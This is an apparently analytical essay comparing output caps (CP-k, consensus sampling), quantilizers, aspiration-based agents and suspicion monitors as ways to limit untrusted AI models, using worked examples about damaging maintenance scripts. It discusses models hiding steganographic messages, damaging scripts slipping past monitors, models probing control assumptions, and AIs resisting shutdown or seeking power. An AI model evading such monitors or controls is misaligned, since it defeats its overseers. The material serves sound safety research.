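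More exactly, the multiplier on τ(y) is 2ᵏ times the average number of draws, which never exceeds either R or 1/ν. When half of the scripts pass and the company stops after four, it draws 1.875 scripts per job on average, so the cap is 15. In one job out of 16, all four scripts fail and no maintenance happens that night.

The company could also use a script from the trusted model whenever the untrusted model's script fails. There is no redrawing in this version. An output y can come from the untrusted model, with probability at most 2ᵏ · τ(y), or from the trusted model after a rejection, with probability (1 − ν) · τ(y). Adding the two gives

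P(y) ≤ (2ᵏ + 1 − ν) · τ(y).

A low acceptance rate hardly changes the cap here. With k = 3, the cap is 8.5 when half of the scripts pass and approaches 9 when almost none do. The table compares the three rules by the largest number of jobs in 100,000 in which the company runs the damaging script.

| After a rejection | Half of the scripts pass | Only the damaging script passes |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw until a script passes | 16 | 100,000 |
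| Redraw, but stop after four draws | 15 | 32 |
| Use a trusted script | 8.5 | 9 |

Replacement has the lowest risk and always returns a script, but it discards more of the untrusted model's work. When half of the scripts pass, half of the jobs run a script by the stronger, untrusted model, compared with about 94 per cent with four draws. If the untrusted model's scripts almost never pass, replacement amounts to imitating the weaker, trusted model, which is a fairly harmless failure.

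These figures are all based on an assumed rate of one in 100,000 for the trusted model. If the actual rate is one in 1,000, every entry in the last row rises a hundredfold, as it would for a quantilizer.

### Two copied pictures

Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on image models, using two trusted models that were each trained on half of the data. If each protected work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half could reproduce it only by accident. CP-k compares each output with both models and accepts it only if it passes both comparisons. This makes a suitable reference easier to get, because only at least one of the two models has to be safe for each protected work.

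The researchers used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, and added many copies of two other pictures that stood in for protected works. The copies made up about 2 per cent of the training set. A model trained on all the data reproduced both pictures, and each of the two models trained on half the data reproduced the one in its training data. With k = 500, CP-k rejected 3.5 per cent of the full model's images. The researchers then drew 2,000 images from the filtered model and found neither picture among them.

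How tight the cap has to be depends on how rare the harm is under the trusted model. A threshold of 500 bits allows an image to be 2⁵⁰⁰ times as likely as under that model. Such a cap would give no protection in the case of the maintenance scripts, since any k above about 16.6 lets a one-in-100,000 event become a certainty. It may still protect against exact copying, because on the paper's rough estimate, a model that had never seen a given picture would produce it with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, and even a factor of 2⁵⁰¹ leaves that chance negligible.

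The experiment succeeded because the images' log ratios fell into two separate clusters, one consisting of the copies, so any threshold between the clusters would have worked. This is a simpler explanation than the bound. The result is good evidence that the ratio can pick out unwanted outputs without a description of them, at least when a model has memorized them. But we can't infer from it how well the ratio would work on a model whose harmful outputs have ratios close to those of its ordinary ones, where only the theorem helps.

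The ratio is also hard to compute for image models of this type, which start from noise and refine it in many steps. Many different paths can end in the same picture, and the picture's probability is the sum over all of them. That sum is too much to compute, so Vyas and colleagues applied the test to the path. The guarantee carries over to the picture, but the ratios for whole paths are probably larger than they need to be. They remark that language models don't have this problem because the text is the whole path, which is true of a model that answers directly. But a model that writes pages of reasoning before it produces a script seems to have the same problem, since many lines of reasoning can end in the same script.

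### The same test, used for speed

Speculative decoding, a technique for making large language models faster, relies on nearly the same acceptance test. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022), a small, quick model drafts several tokens ahead. The large model, whose output the user wants, then checks them all at once, which takes much less time than writing them one by one.

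The large model is the reference here, so call its distribution τ and the drafting model's μ. The procedure for one token x is:

1. Draw x from μ.
2. Accept x with probability τ(x)/μ(x), or with certainty if this ratio is 1 or more.
3. After a rejection, draw a token from what is left over, meaning the distribution proportional to τ(x) − μ(x) wherever that difference is positive.

The first two steps return x with probability min(μ(x), τ(x)). The third step adds τ(x) − min(μ(x), τ(x)). The sum is τ(x), so the text has the same distribution as text from the large model alone.

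This guarantee holds for any drafting model. Leviathan and colleagues tried one that was only a table of how often one token follows another. In English-to-German translation, about a fifth of its guesses passed, and it still made a model with 11 billion parameters roughly 1.25 times as fast. A better drafting model saves more time but doesn't change the distribution of the text.

But matching the reference exactly also removes any benefit from a more capable drafting model. If the company used its trusted model as the reference and its untrusted model for drafting, it would get scripts with exactly the trusted model's faults and skill. This corresponds to a quantilizer with q = 1.

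Leviathan and colleagues describe loosening the test with a "lenience" factor l between 0 and 1. The rule multiplies μ(x) by l before the comparison, so a token passes with probability τ(x)/(l · μ(x)), up to a maximum of 1. No token can then be more than 1/l times as likely as under the large model. With l = 1/10, a token that the large model would produce once in a million draws appears at most once in 100,000. The rule sets no lower limit, so some tokens may become much rarer than under the large model.

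In Vyas and colleagues' smoothed variant of CP-k, the probability of accepting a borderline output falls gradually as the ratio rises. If l = 2⁻ᵏ and there is one trusted model, this variant's acceptance test is identical to the lenient one. The two rules differ in whether they test a whole output or a single token, and in what they do after a rejection.

The table gives the effect of lenience on the translation task, with a drafting model of 77 million parameters.

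| Lenience | Cap on each token | Draft tokens accepted | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 62% | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 2 | 71% | 3.1 times |
| 0.3 | about 3 | 76% | 3.6 times |
| 0.1 | 10 | 84% | 5 times |

The acceptance rate rises with the cap, as it does for CP-k. However, the caps in this table apply to single tokens, and they multiply over a text. A cap of 2 on each token lets a 100-token script become up to 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely, so someone who wants to limit risk has to apply the cap to the whole script.

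Loosening the test can also change the text in unintended ways. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) evaluates five published rules for relaxed checking on six benchmarks, with twelve pairs of large and drafting models. It reports that the relaxed rules consistently produce longer outputs than the exact rule does. Longer text isn't dangerous, but it shows that small permitted departures from the reference can add up to a systematic one.

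The third step of speculative decoding could slightly improve replacement. When the company rejects a script and draws another from the trusted model, the replacement is sometimes a script that the untrusted model already writes too often. Drawing from the leftover distribution instead avoids this and lowers the cap from 2ᵏ + 1 − ν to 2ᵏ. In the running example, the cap would fall only from 8.5 to 8, so the change may not be worth the trouble.

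### When nobody knows which model to trust

CP-k needs a reference that the operators have already identified as safe. Kalai and colleagues assume less. They have n models and assume that at least s of them are safe, but they don't know which. The remaining models may be malicious. Their algorithm, consensus sampling, builds on the work of Vyas and colleagues and runs for at most R rounds:

1. Pick one of the n models at random and draw an output y from it.
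2. Work out the probability that each of the n models gives to y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all n.
4. If y fails, start another round. After R failed rounds, abstain.

The third step treats an output as probably safe if several models could easily have produced it, because even if the model that wrote it is malicious, a safe one would have written the same thing about as often. It has to treat an output as suspect if only one model was likely to produce it, even when that model is simply better than the others.

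The central theorem is that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The proof starts with a single round, where the chance of drawing y is the average of the probabilities that all n models give it. Multiplying by the acceptance probability gives the chance of returning y, which is the average of the s smallest of those probabilities. No group of s models can have a lower average, so this chance is at most the average for the s safest models. Summing over all unsafe outputs shows that the risk of one round is at most the average risk of those models, and R rounds multiply the risk by at most R.

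As with Taylor's bound, nobody has to know which outputs are unsafe. The theorem also limits how much hidden information an output can carry.

Suppose the company has three models. Two of them write the damaging script once in 100,000 times and the third writes it every time. If the company picked a model at random for each job, it would run the script in a third of its jobs. Under consensus sampling with s = 2, the two smallest probabilities of the script average 1 in 100,000, and all three average about a third. Dividing the first average by the second gives the script about a 3 in 100,000 chance of being accepted when it is drawn. The company draws it in about a third of the rounds, so the risk is about 1 in 100,000 per round. With R = 4, the risk per job is at most about 4 in 100,000.

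The method also works with one trusted and one untrusted model if n = 2 and s = 1. The risk over four rounds is again at most 4 in 100,000, compared with 32 in 100,000 for CP-k with k = 3, because in a single round consensus sampling never gives an output a higher probability than the smaller of the two models' probabilities. However, it abstains more often, and a malicious model can force it to abstain by producing only outputs that the trusted model would not write.

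The chance that all R rounds fail is (1 − Z)ᴿ, where Z is the probability that a single round succeeds. Z depends on how much the models' distributions overlap, and separately trained models may overlap very little on long texts. To reduce abstentions, Kalai and colleagues suggest multiplying the acceptance probability by a slack factor 2ᴸ and capping the result at 1. The bound on risk then becomes R · 2ᴸ, which has the same form as the bound for CP-k with a limited number of draws.

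Consensus sampling has also been proved optimal in the sense that, for given models and a given s, any rule with a different output distribution either abstains more often or has a worse worst-case guarantee. Taylor's optimality result was that a quantilizer gets the highest proxy score its cap allows. Consensus sampling uses no proxy score and instead maximizes the chance of returning an output.

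#### Hidden card numbers

Kalai and colleagues chose harms that inspection cannot catch. Their main example is steganography, which hides a message inside an ordinary-looking image or text. Some steganographic schemes are provably undetectable from the output alone. Comparing probabilities can still reveal that a message is there, because the model that hid it assigns its own output a far higher probability than an ordinary model does.

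Their image experiment used three sources and 30 prompts, such as a request for a horse running through a meadow. Two sources generated ordinary images with the model Janus-Pro-7B. The third used the same model but hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in each image. A decoder recovered the full number from all 150 images the third source made, although they looked normal. The researchers then ran consensus sampling with s = 2 once for each prompt.

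No hidden number got through at any setting. Choosing a source at random would have let one through a third of the time. The table gives the abstention rates, and its last column shows what the formula predicts if the two ordinary sources give every image the same probability and the third source never draws an image that they would plausibly make. Under these assumptions, each round succeeds half the time.

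| Rounds | Abstained | 95% interval | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 20–56% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 10–42% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 2–27% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 0–12% | 6.25% |

The results fit the prediction, but 30 prompts can't establish much. The 95 per cent interval for the rate of unsafe outputs runs from 0 to 12 per cent at every setting, so the experiment alone is compatible with one hidden number in every nine images. The set-up was also about as favourable as it could be. The two safe sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly, and the malicious source was fully deterministic, which made its images stand out as sharply as possible. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check, which seems right, because confidence in the method has to come from the proof.

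A second experiment shows more clearly what the guarantee depends on. The outputs were strings of 64 random bits, in which an unsafe source hid a message of 1 to 16 bits. Half of all random strings contain a given one-bit message by chance, so consensus sampling isn't expected to suppress it. About 1.5 in 100,000 contain a given 16-bit message, which is close to the rate of damaging scripts in the running example. Over 20,000 trials per setting, the algorithm suppressed longer messages more strongly, as expected from the theorem.

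Consensus sampling is much less help against faults that the models share. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in more than n − s models. But Kalai and colleagues concede that current models are often vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training. Flawed proxies look more like jailbreaks than backdoors in this respect. If the company trained all three of its models to write fast scripts that pass the same tests, they would probably all learn to skip the backup and so agree on scripts that leave it out.

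### A few bits of choice

An external cap of 16 gives the same guarantee as a 1/16-quantilizer and has the same limit on usefulness. By Taylor's second result, no rule with a cap of 16 can have a higher average proxy score than the quantilizer. In the earlier figures, the fastest 10 per cent of the trusted model's scripts save 20 minutes on average and the fastest 1 per cent save 30, so the 1/16-quantilizer must save between 20 and 30 minutes on average. CP-k with this cap could not save as much as 30 minutes on average, even if the untrusted model could write a harmless script that saves 35 every time.

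So if the company has a good proxy score and only wants to raise it, it could quantilize over scripts drawn from the trusted model and wouldn't need the untrusted one. The case for CP-k is stronger when the untrusted model is better in ways the proxy doesn't measure, such as writing scripts that are easier for engineers to read. A quantilizer needs a score to rank the options, whereas CP-k relies on the untrusted model's preferences.

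A cap of 16 limits selection relative to the trusted model to four bits, three from k and one from redrawing. With R = 4 and no assumption about the acceptance rate, the limit is five bits.

A contributor to an online alignment forum has argued that a quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits, give or take a constant number of bits.

If about one random strategy in 2ⁿ starts with the description of the best strategy that n bits can describe, and ignores whatever follows, then that fraction of random strategies behaves like the best one. A quantilizer whose q is no larger than this fraction does at least as well, because it picks only strategies that score at least as high.

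We can show that the optimizer does at least as well as the quantilizer by using a fixed pseudo-random procedure to draw a long list of strategies from the reference distribution. The optimizer then only has to name an entry on the list. For a 0.01-quantilizer over the trusted model's scripts, a list of 512 has a more than 99 per cent chance of containing at least one of the fastest 1 per cent. Naming any entry takes nine bits, compared with the quantilizer's 6.6 bits of selection.

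Another contributor gives an everyday example in which people steering a robot by joystick manage to make coffee about half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer trained on their attempts would do better, and it is equivalent to an imitation of those people plus a superintelligence that may send two bits.

The equivalence has been used to argue against quantilizers. Researchers at MIRI had already considered making an AI safe by restricting its inputs and outputs, and were generally not satisfied with that approach. On this argument, if quantilizing is only another way of restricting output, then quantilizers are a failure too.

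The equivalence seems right about capability, but the conclusion about safety doesn't follow, because the argument compares only how well the two systems score. What a few bits can do depends on what they select from. An optimizer that sends nine bits to an unrestricted computer might start any program with a short enough name. An optimizer that uses nine bits to pick one of 512 scripts written by the trusted model can run a damaging one only if the list contains one, which happens in about one in 200 jobs. The first half of the argument uses random strategies as its reference, but there is no reason to think those are safe on average. They are also nearly useless, since a robot given random motor commands mostly twitches.

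If the reference is safe, the equivalence favours an external cap, because a designer can get a quantilizer's performance by narrowing the optimizer's choice without building restraint into its goals. Kalai and colleagues prove something close to this for their algorithm, in which the unsafe models affect the result only through a choice among R + 1 options.

But the two designs are equivalent only in what they output. One contains a very strong optimizer searching for the best use of its few bits, and a commenter replying in the same discussion pointed out that this may make it more likely to interfere with the hardware it runs on.

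## The case that mildness must lie in the search itself

A quantilizer and a strong optimizer limited to a few bits of output may choose equally good scripts, but only the optimizer runs a hard search. Some people in AI safety think this difference matters more than the outputs. They want the company to build a system that doesn't search that hard, and to keep the output cap only in case the design is flawed.

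### Searches for ways to cause harm

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* is probably the clearest statement of this view. It proposes that advanced AI should be designed so that the system and its operators never come into conflict. The entry treats an AI system as a collection of searches for strategies, none of which should be looking for ways to hurt people.

Suppose the operators disconnect a system's computers to keep it off the internet. If the system would go online given the chance, they are relying on its search for a way online to fail. This works only if they have closed every route the search might otherwise find, including routes they haven't thought of. They can't check this by listing routes, because the list would contain only routes that people have thought of.

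Arbital also argues that whoever chooses to run a program is responsible for everything that happens inside the computer, because it all follows from that code, even if the system later rewrites it. A computation that tries to hurt its operators is therefore a design error from the moment it starts. Even if it never succeeds, it wastes computing power by working against the system's purpose.

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* sorts safety measures by what would happen if the system suddenly got internet access:

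- Under direction, the system would use the connection well, because it wants good outcomes and understands which actions lead to them.
- Under limitation, the system would ignore the connection, because its programmers haven't cleared it to think about that domain.
- Under opposition, the system would misuse the connection if it could, and the operators try to stop it.

A mild search is closest to limitation because it stops before reaching the strange solutions where the proxy score fails, whereas rejecting or rewriting a model's scripts is opposition.

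Arbital doesn't object to opposition as a fallback. Engineers put a concrete shell around a nuclear reactor in case the core melts, but they don't plan for a meltdown and count on the shell. By the same reasoning, the company should have a cap but be very surprised if it ever rejects a damaging script. In the earlier example, the ratio test had to hold back an untrusted model that skipped the backup in 90 per cent of its scripts. Someone who accepts the principle would object that the company was routinely relying on what should be a fallback.

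The argument about unforeseen routes is strongest against measures that block particular strategies. A ratio cap doesn't rely on a list of forbidden scripts, which could have gaps, because its bound holds for any distribution μ, including one that comes from a superhuman search. But the bound covers only the scripts that the company runs. It assumes that the model affects the world only through those scripts, that the company computes both probabilities correctly, and that the trusted model is as safe as the company believes. A model working against the company might look for failures in these assumptions, and no theorem about μ rules them out. The cap leaves fewer things to get wrong than a list of blocked strategies does, but it doesn't remove the contest that Arbital recommends avoiding.

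The principle is also much easier to state than to follow, and Arbital calls implementing it a major open problem. An AI that fetches coffee can't fetch it after someone switches it off. If its designers reward it for having an off-switch, it has a reason to keep people from pressing the switch. If they reward it for letting people switch it off when they want to, it has a reason to change what people want. They could try to stop it from thinking about the switch, but an accurate model of the world includes the switch. If a general search for ways to get coffee is clever enough, it will include a search for ways to stay switched on. A search that stopped at the first adequate plan might never consider them, which is part of the appeal of mild optimization.

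### Reflective stability

Such a search helps only if it stays mild. The researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer has an easy way to stop being one. His satisficer has a utility function U and is content once the expected value of U reaches a target. If it wants nine paperclips, it can stop when it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. His argument rests on an inequality:

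E[U, given that some agent maximizes U] ≥ E[U, given that the same agent only satisfices U].

The maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and the satisficer sometimes doesn't, so the maximizer does at least as well. Armstrong makes an exception for worlds in which others punish agents for being maximizers. If the satisficer has a complicated plan that would reach its target, it could also reach the target by turning itself into a maximizer and leaving the plan to it. For a system that can modify itself, this may well be simpler.

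Readers objected that a satisficer whose plan already reaches the target has no reason to become a maximizer. This seems right, but it has no reason not to either, since both courses are good enough. One reader described a case in which becoming a maximizer is the only way to reach the target. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips and appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and ten if she turns down the nine. As a satisficer, she would take the nine, so before the toss she expects ½ · 8 + ½ · 9 = 8.5. As a maximizer, she would hold out for ten, so she expects ½ · 8 + ½ · 10 = 9, which meets her target.

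Sally wouldn't have to rewrite herself if she could choose a whole strategy in advance, because she would resolve to refuse the nine. Armstrong accepted this point and concluded that a satisficer of that kind already behaves like a maximizer in many situations. Another reader proposed putting the limit into the utility function, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. The result is still a maximizer, but with a bounded utility function. It would keep counting its paperclips to make sure it had nine, much as the pink-car maximizer keeps painting.

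So "want" is a little too strong. A satisficing rule doesn't determine which of the acceptable options the agent takes, and becoming a maximizer is often one of them. GreaterWrong's *Satisficer* page lists a 2015 post by Armstrong titled *Satisficers' undefined behaviour*, which seems a better name for the problem.

Yudkowsky describes the same gap by distinguishing reflective consistency from reflective stability. Satisficing is reflectively consistent because a satisficer will approve of its own way of deciding, but it isn't reflectively stable because the satisficer will also approve of other ways, including maximization.

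The problem can arise without the system completely rewriting itself. A system can add optimization to its surroundings in many small ways, since even a thermostat pushes one part of the world towards a particular temperature. At many steps inside the system, taking the top-ranked option is just as easy as taking a random good one. Counting effort doesn't help either. Yudkowsky points out that even a very intelligent human who wanted to avoid unreasonable effort would at some point build an AI to do the rest, because that would be less work.

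He therefore wants the optimizing power of anything the system creates to count against the system, whether or not creating an optimizer was its goal. A plan to build a hard optimizer would fail this test even if it took little work, while a plan to build another mild optimizer might pass. But the test needs a way to measure optimization, and Taylor and colleagues said in 2016 that they didn't have one.

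### Scripts that search

Reflective stability matters to the company because a script is also something an AI system builds. The company may have applied only four bits of selection when it chose a script, but the script can install a tuning program that applies far more by trying millions of database settings a night.

The ratio cap covers scripts like this to the same extent as a quantilizer does. The proof still applies because a script's hidden cost includes any damage done by a program it starts. However, the limit is useful only if the trusted model rarely writes such scripts.

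If tuning programs appear in one out of 50 database scripts, a cap of 16 allows them in up to 32 per cent of jobs. If they appear in more than one in 16, the cap does not limit them. A hard search fails Yudkowsky's test however common it is, whereas the cap allows searches that are common. Allowing them would be reasonable if common searches were harmless, and the trusted model's safety on average is some evidence that they are.

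That evidence is weaker if the untrusted model does the search. Suppose ordinary scripts ask an AI model to pick the database settings, and the company has connected them to its untrusted model. The script passes the test because it is ordinary, and the model's answer then takes effect without being tested. To keep the guarantee, the company would have to apply a cap to those answers as well.

The cap also leaves the untrusted model unchanged. If the company later runs the model without the cap, it has a hard optimizer again, whereas a system whose own search was mild would stay mild. A design fails Arbital's "omnipotence test" if the system would cause a disaster if it suddenly became all-powerful. A capped maximizer fails this test no matter how much the cap is improved.

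### Aspiration-based agents

SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximize, has tried to design a search that is mild from the start. The team assumes that an advanced AI must never aim to maximize any function of the state of the world. It also assumes that people must write the AI's decision rule, because a rule that emerges from training might maximize something. The AI may learn a model of the world, but the decision rule stays separate from it.

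The agent's goal is an "aspiration", which in the simplest version is a number that some total should equal on average. A satisficer aims for at least its target, so it may maximize and still succeed, but an agent that aims for exactly its target would often fail if it maximized.

One easy way to hit the target is to choose at random, with the right odds, between the policy that maximizes the total and the policy that minimizes it. This would be disastrous. An agent asked to restore the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level might toss a coin between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The SatisfIA algorithm is meant to avoid such extremes:

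1. For each state and action, work out the lowest and highest average totals that any policy could reach from there.
2. Give each available action a target of its own, which is the current target or the nearest value within that action's range.
3. Pick one action whose target is no higher than the current target and one whose target is no lower.
4. Choose between these two at random, with odds that make their targets average out to the current one.
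5. After the action, give the new state a target at the same relative position within its own range, and start again.

The team illustrates this with a trip to buy apples. The agent can walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets it there two times in three and otherwise brings it home with nothing. At the market, it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Its target is three apples. Walking can yield an average of 3 to 6 apples, so an agent that walks arrives with a target of 3 and buys one pack. Public transport can yield an average of 2 to 4. Because 3 is the midpoint of that range, an agent that arrives by public transport has its target reset to the midpoint of the market's range, 4.5, and buys one or two packs with equal probability. Over the whole trip, an agent that takes public transport comes home with zero, three or six apples, each a third of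 the time.

Both choices meet the goal, though walking is clearly better for someone who needs three apples today. Usually only one or a few policies maximize a given total, but a great many reach a target, so the agent can choose a safe one.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend the method to several totals at once. The user gives a set of acceptable combinations, such as ten apples or oranges in all, at no more than one euro each. The algorithm finds a few reference policies whose average results surround a point in this set. At each step, it picks one candidate action freely and one in the direction of each reference policy's result. It then chooses among the candidates at random, making the freely chosen action as likely as it can while keeping the average totals acceptable. They prove that, in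 finite environments where no state recurs, the average totals will fall in the acceptable set if the agent's model of the world is correct and the reference policies' average results surround some acceptable point.

This guarantee is about meeting the goal, and it doesn't make the agent safe. A script that skips the backup can hit a target running time as exactly as one that runs it. Safety has to come from how the agent chooses among the ways to meet the goal.

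A quantilizer would use that freedom to choose at random. The SatisfIA team wants explicit safety criteria as well, for two reasons. The number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so ranking whole policies and drawing from the top of the list soon becomes impractical. One of the team has also argued, in an online discussion, that harmful ways of meeting a goal may be too common for a uniformly random choice to avoid them.

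Dima and colleagues still regard randomness as useful, since a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. Their agent draws actions at random with a preference for safer ones. They advise against taking the action with the best safety scores, because that would be another hard optimization.

One of their criteria, "disordering potential", measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future, either by malfunctioning or on purpose. A script that skips the backup gives the agent no obvious new power to cause disorder, so this criterion would probably miss it. Another criterion is distance from a default policy, which the agent might learn by watching people do similar tasks. For a single step, the distance is log(p/τ(a)), where τ(a) is the default policy's probability of action a and p is a fixed, rough guess at the agent's own probability of that action.

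This second criterion is closely related to quantilizers. The agent picks each candidate action with probability proportional to exp(−w · distance), where w is the weight on the criterion. If distance from the default is the only criterion, w is , and the agent ignores later steps, it draws candidates in proportion to their probability under the default policy, τ(a), just as a quantilizer draws from its reference distribution. So this criterion can catch a missing backup, even if nobody thought of backups, by comparing the agent's actions with ordinary behaviour. The external cap relies on the same comparison, and both fail if ordinary behaviour isn't safe.

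The evidence for aspiration-based agents consists mostly of proofs. Dima and colleagues ran numerical experiments on small random decision trees, with two actions and two possible results at each step. They found that the number of attempts needed to find the reference policies grows roughly in proportion to the number of totals, but they didn't test whether the resulting agents were safe. They also mention preliminary results suggesting that reinforcement learning could replace exact planning when there is only one total. None of this demonstrates a mild search in a large model. The SatisfIA assumptions also rule out a single large neural network that makes the decisions itself, which is what most current AI agents are. A language model could perhaps supply the model of the world, but someone would have to build the rest of the agent around it, which an external cap doesn't require.

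### Seeking power without maximizing

A search can settle for less than the best and still seek power. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) count an agent as seeking power when it moves to states from which it could do well at many different goals. From such states, the agent can usually still reach many outcomes.

They illustrate the idea with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose a game can end in three ways: a ghost eats Pac-Man at once, or he survives and reaches a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. A maximizer keeps Pac-Man alive under four of them. A satisficer that picks at random among endings worth at least 3 keeps him alive every time under two assignments and half the time under the other four. Averaged over all six, Pac-Man survives two-thirds of the time with either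 agent. Accepting a 5 in place of a 10 doesn't weaken the tendency to stay alive, because that tendency comes from Pac-Man surviving in two of the three endings.

The general result applies to "retargetable" decision rules. Suppose we compare a small set of outcomes with a larger one, such as the outcomes that require the agent to gain power first. A rule is retargetable towards the larger set if, whenever a goal makes it favour the smaller set, swapping the utilities of some outcomes makes it favour the larger one. If n such swaps always work and lead to different goals, then among all the versions of any goal made by reshuffling its utilities between outcomes, those that favour the larger set outnumber those that favour the smaller set by at least n to 1. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, when the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, this holds for every rule that considers only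 the expected utilities of the options, including satisficers and some quantilizers.

The theorem has several important conditions. It counts every reshuffled goal equally, including absurd ones nobody would give an AI. It requires the options to have a kind of symmetry that real situations have only roughly. The agent must also choose among final outcomes and be able to bring them about. For example, a Pac-Man who moves at random soon dies, even though choosing a final outcome at random would usually keep him alive.

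Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods will meet this last condition more often. In Montezuma's Revenge, a hard game with few rewards, an older learning method called DQN never gets out of the first room, so changing the reward can't retarget it to later rooms. A method that explores well can learn to fetch whichever item carries the most reward. Being able to direct an agent to many different tasks makes it both useful and retargetable.

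For quantilizers, the reference distribution must also give every option the same probability. If 999 out of 1,000 options require the agent to gain power first, sampling from a uniform reference yields one of those 99.9 per cent of the time, before any selection takes place. Such a reference isn't safe on average, so the cost bound gives no useful guarantee.

When the reference distribution is uneven, the counting argument can fail completely. Suppose the distribution gives the ghost a probability of 98 per cent and each fruit 1 per cent. A 0.5-quantilizer then ends with the ghost at least 96 per cent of the time under all six assignments of utility. It would play Pac-Man very badly, but the same arithmetic protects the company. If the trusted model almost never writes scripts that grant themselves extra access to the company's systems, the cap keeps such scripts rare, whatever goal the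 untrusted model has.

Turner and Tadepalli's result therefore counts against internal mildness that consists only of a lower standard or a random choice among all outcomes. The SatisfIA researcher who argued for explicit criteria has replied that aspiration-based agents don't choose uniformly among the plans that meet their goal, so the result shouldn't apply to them. This reply seems correct about the theorem, since the safety criteria are based on more than expected utility. But the agent's safety then depends entirely on how good those criteria are.

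Researchers also dispute how much such theorems tell us about real AI systems. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, argues that predictions of catastrophe require AI systems with a wide range of goals to pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity, and that the theorems fail to establish that they would. Turner and Tadepalli say they haven't proved that anyone will build such systems. But the Pac-Man comparison doesn't depend on this dispute, and it is enough to show that a satisficer can favour staying in the game as strongly as a maximizer does.

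## Does a suspicion threshold limit how optimized an accepted action is?

Instead of using CP-k's ratio test, the company could have a monitor score each script for suspicion and accept any that scores below a threshold. This is satisficing on the monitor's score, and it doesn't limit how hard the untrusted model can search for a script that passes.

### What the threshold lets through

Suppose the untrusted model writes damaging scripts 20 per cent of the time, and the monitor flags 90 per cent of the damaging scripts and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Of 1,000 scripts, 200 are damaging, and 20 of those pass. Of the 800 harmless scripts, 760 pass, so 780 scripts pass in total.

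If the company resamples until a script passes, 20 out of every 780 scripts it runs are damaging, or 2.6 per cent. If it replaces each flagged script with one from the trusted model, it runs 20 damaging scripts in 1,000 jobs, or 2.0 per cent, since the trusted scripts are almost never damaging. If it ran only the trusted model's scripts, it would do damage in 0.001 per cent of jobs.

So the monitor usefully cuts the risk by a factor of eight to ten, but the risk is still at least 2,000 times the trusted model's. CP-k with k = 3 and replacement would limit it to nine times the trusted model's.

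The threshold sets no ratio cap at all. Let ν be the probability that a draw from the untrusted model passes the monitor. Resampling returns a passing script y with probability P(y) = μ(y)/ν, so

P(y)/τ(y) = (1/ν) · μ(y)/τ(y).

The factor 1/ν is only 1.28 here, but μ(y)/τ(y) can be arbitrarily large. If the trusted model would write a script once in a billion draws and the untrusted model writes it every night, the script still passes as long as it doesn't look suspicious. No script becomes more than 1.28 times as likely as it was under the untrusted model, but that limit helps little when the untrusted model is the source of the problem.

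Passing the monitor multiplies the odds of damage by 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105, whatever they were before. To reduce the rate of damage from 20 per cent to the trusted model's rate, the company would need a monitor that misses only about one in 26,000 damaging scripts. If the untrusted model did damage in 90 per cent of its scripts, the monitor could miss only about one in 950,000. The ratio test needs no such adjustment because its bound holds for any μ.

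The company presumably measured the 90 per cent detection rate by testing the monitor on a collection of damaging scripts. In the worst case, every damaging script the untrusted model writes is of a kind the monitor misses. All 200 then pass, along with the 760 harmless ones. Replacement leaves damage in 20.0 per cent of jobs and resampling in 20.8 per cent. Resampling is now slightly worse than having no monitor, because it throws away only harmless scripts.

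This can happen even if the model isn't plotting against the company. If its training rewarded scripts that passed a similar review, the damaging scripts it still writes are probably the ones that reviewers tend to miss.

### Drawing again or using a trusted script

Resampling is nearly as safe as replacement, at 2.6 against 2.0 per cent, only if the damage is spread evenly over jobs. Suppose the untrusted model writes only damaging scripts in one job out of five and only harmless ones in the rest. Its overall rate of damaging scripts is still 20 per cent. In a bad job, resampling keeps drawing until the monitor misses a script, which takes ten draws on average. The company then runs that script, so every bad job ends in damage. With replacement, the monitor has only one chance per job to miss a damaging script.

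| Where the damage occurs | Resampling | Up to four draws, then a trusted script | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of scripts in every job | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 90% of scripts in two jobs out of nine | 10.8% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| Every script in one job out of five | 20% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| 20% of scripts in every job, all missed by the monitor | 20.8% | 20.8% | 20.0% |

Resampling does badly in the middle rows because it doesn't account for the fact that a rejection makes a bad job more likely. When the bad scripts all fall in one job out of five, the job is 82 per cent likely to be bad after one rejection and 99 per cent likely after two in a row, so drawing again is then close to the worst thing the company could do.

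*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes the same effect in mathematical problem-solving, where a program checks a model's answers and sometimes accepts wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is wrong equals the share of answers that are wrong, times the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers, divided by the share of all answers it accepts. A low acceptance rate therefore makes an accepted answer less trustworthy. When human experts re-examined a sample of accepted answers, the proportion of wrong ones rose with the number of attempts the model had needed. Language models acting as judges underestimated the problem.

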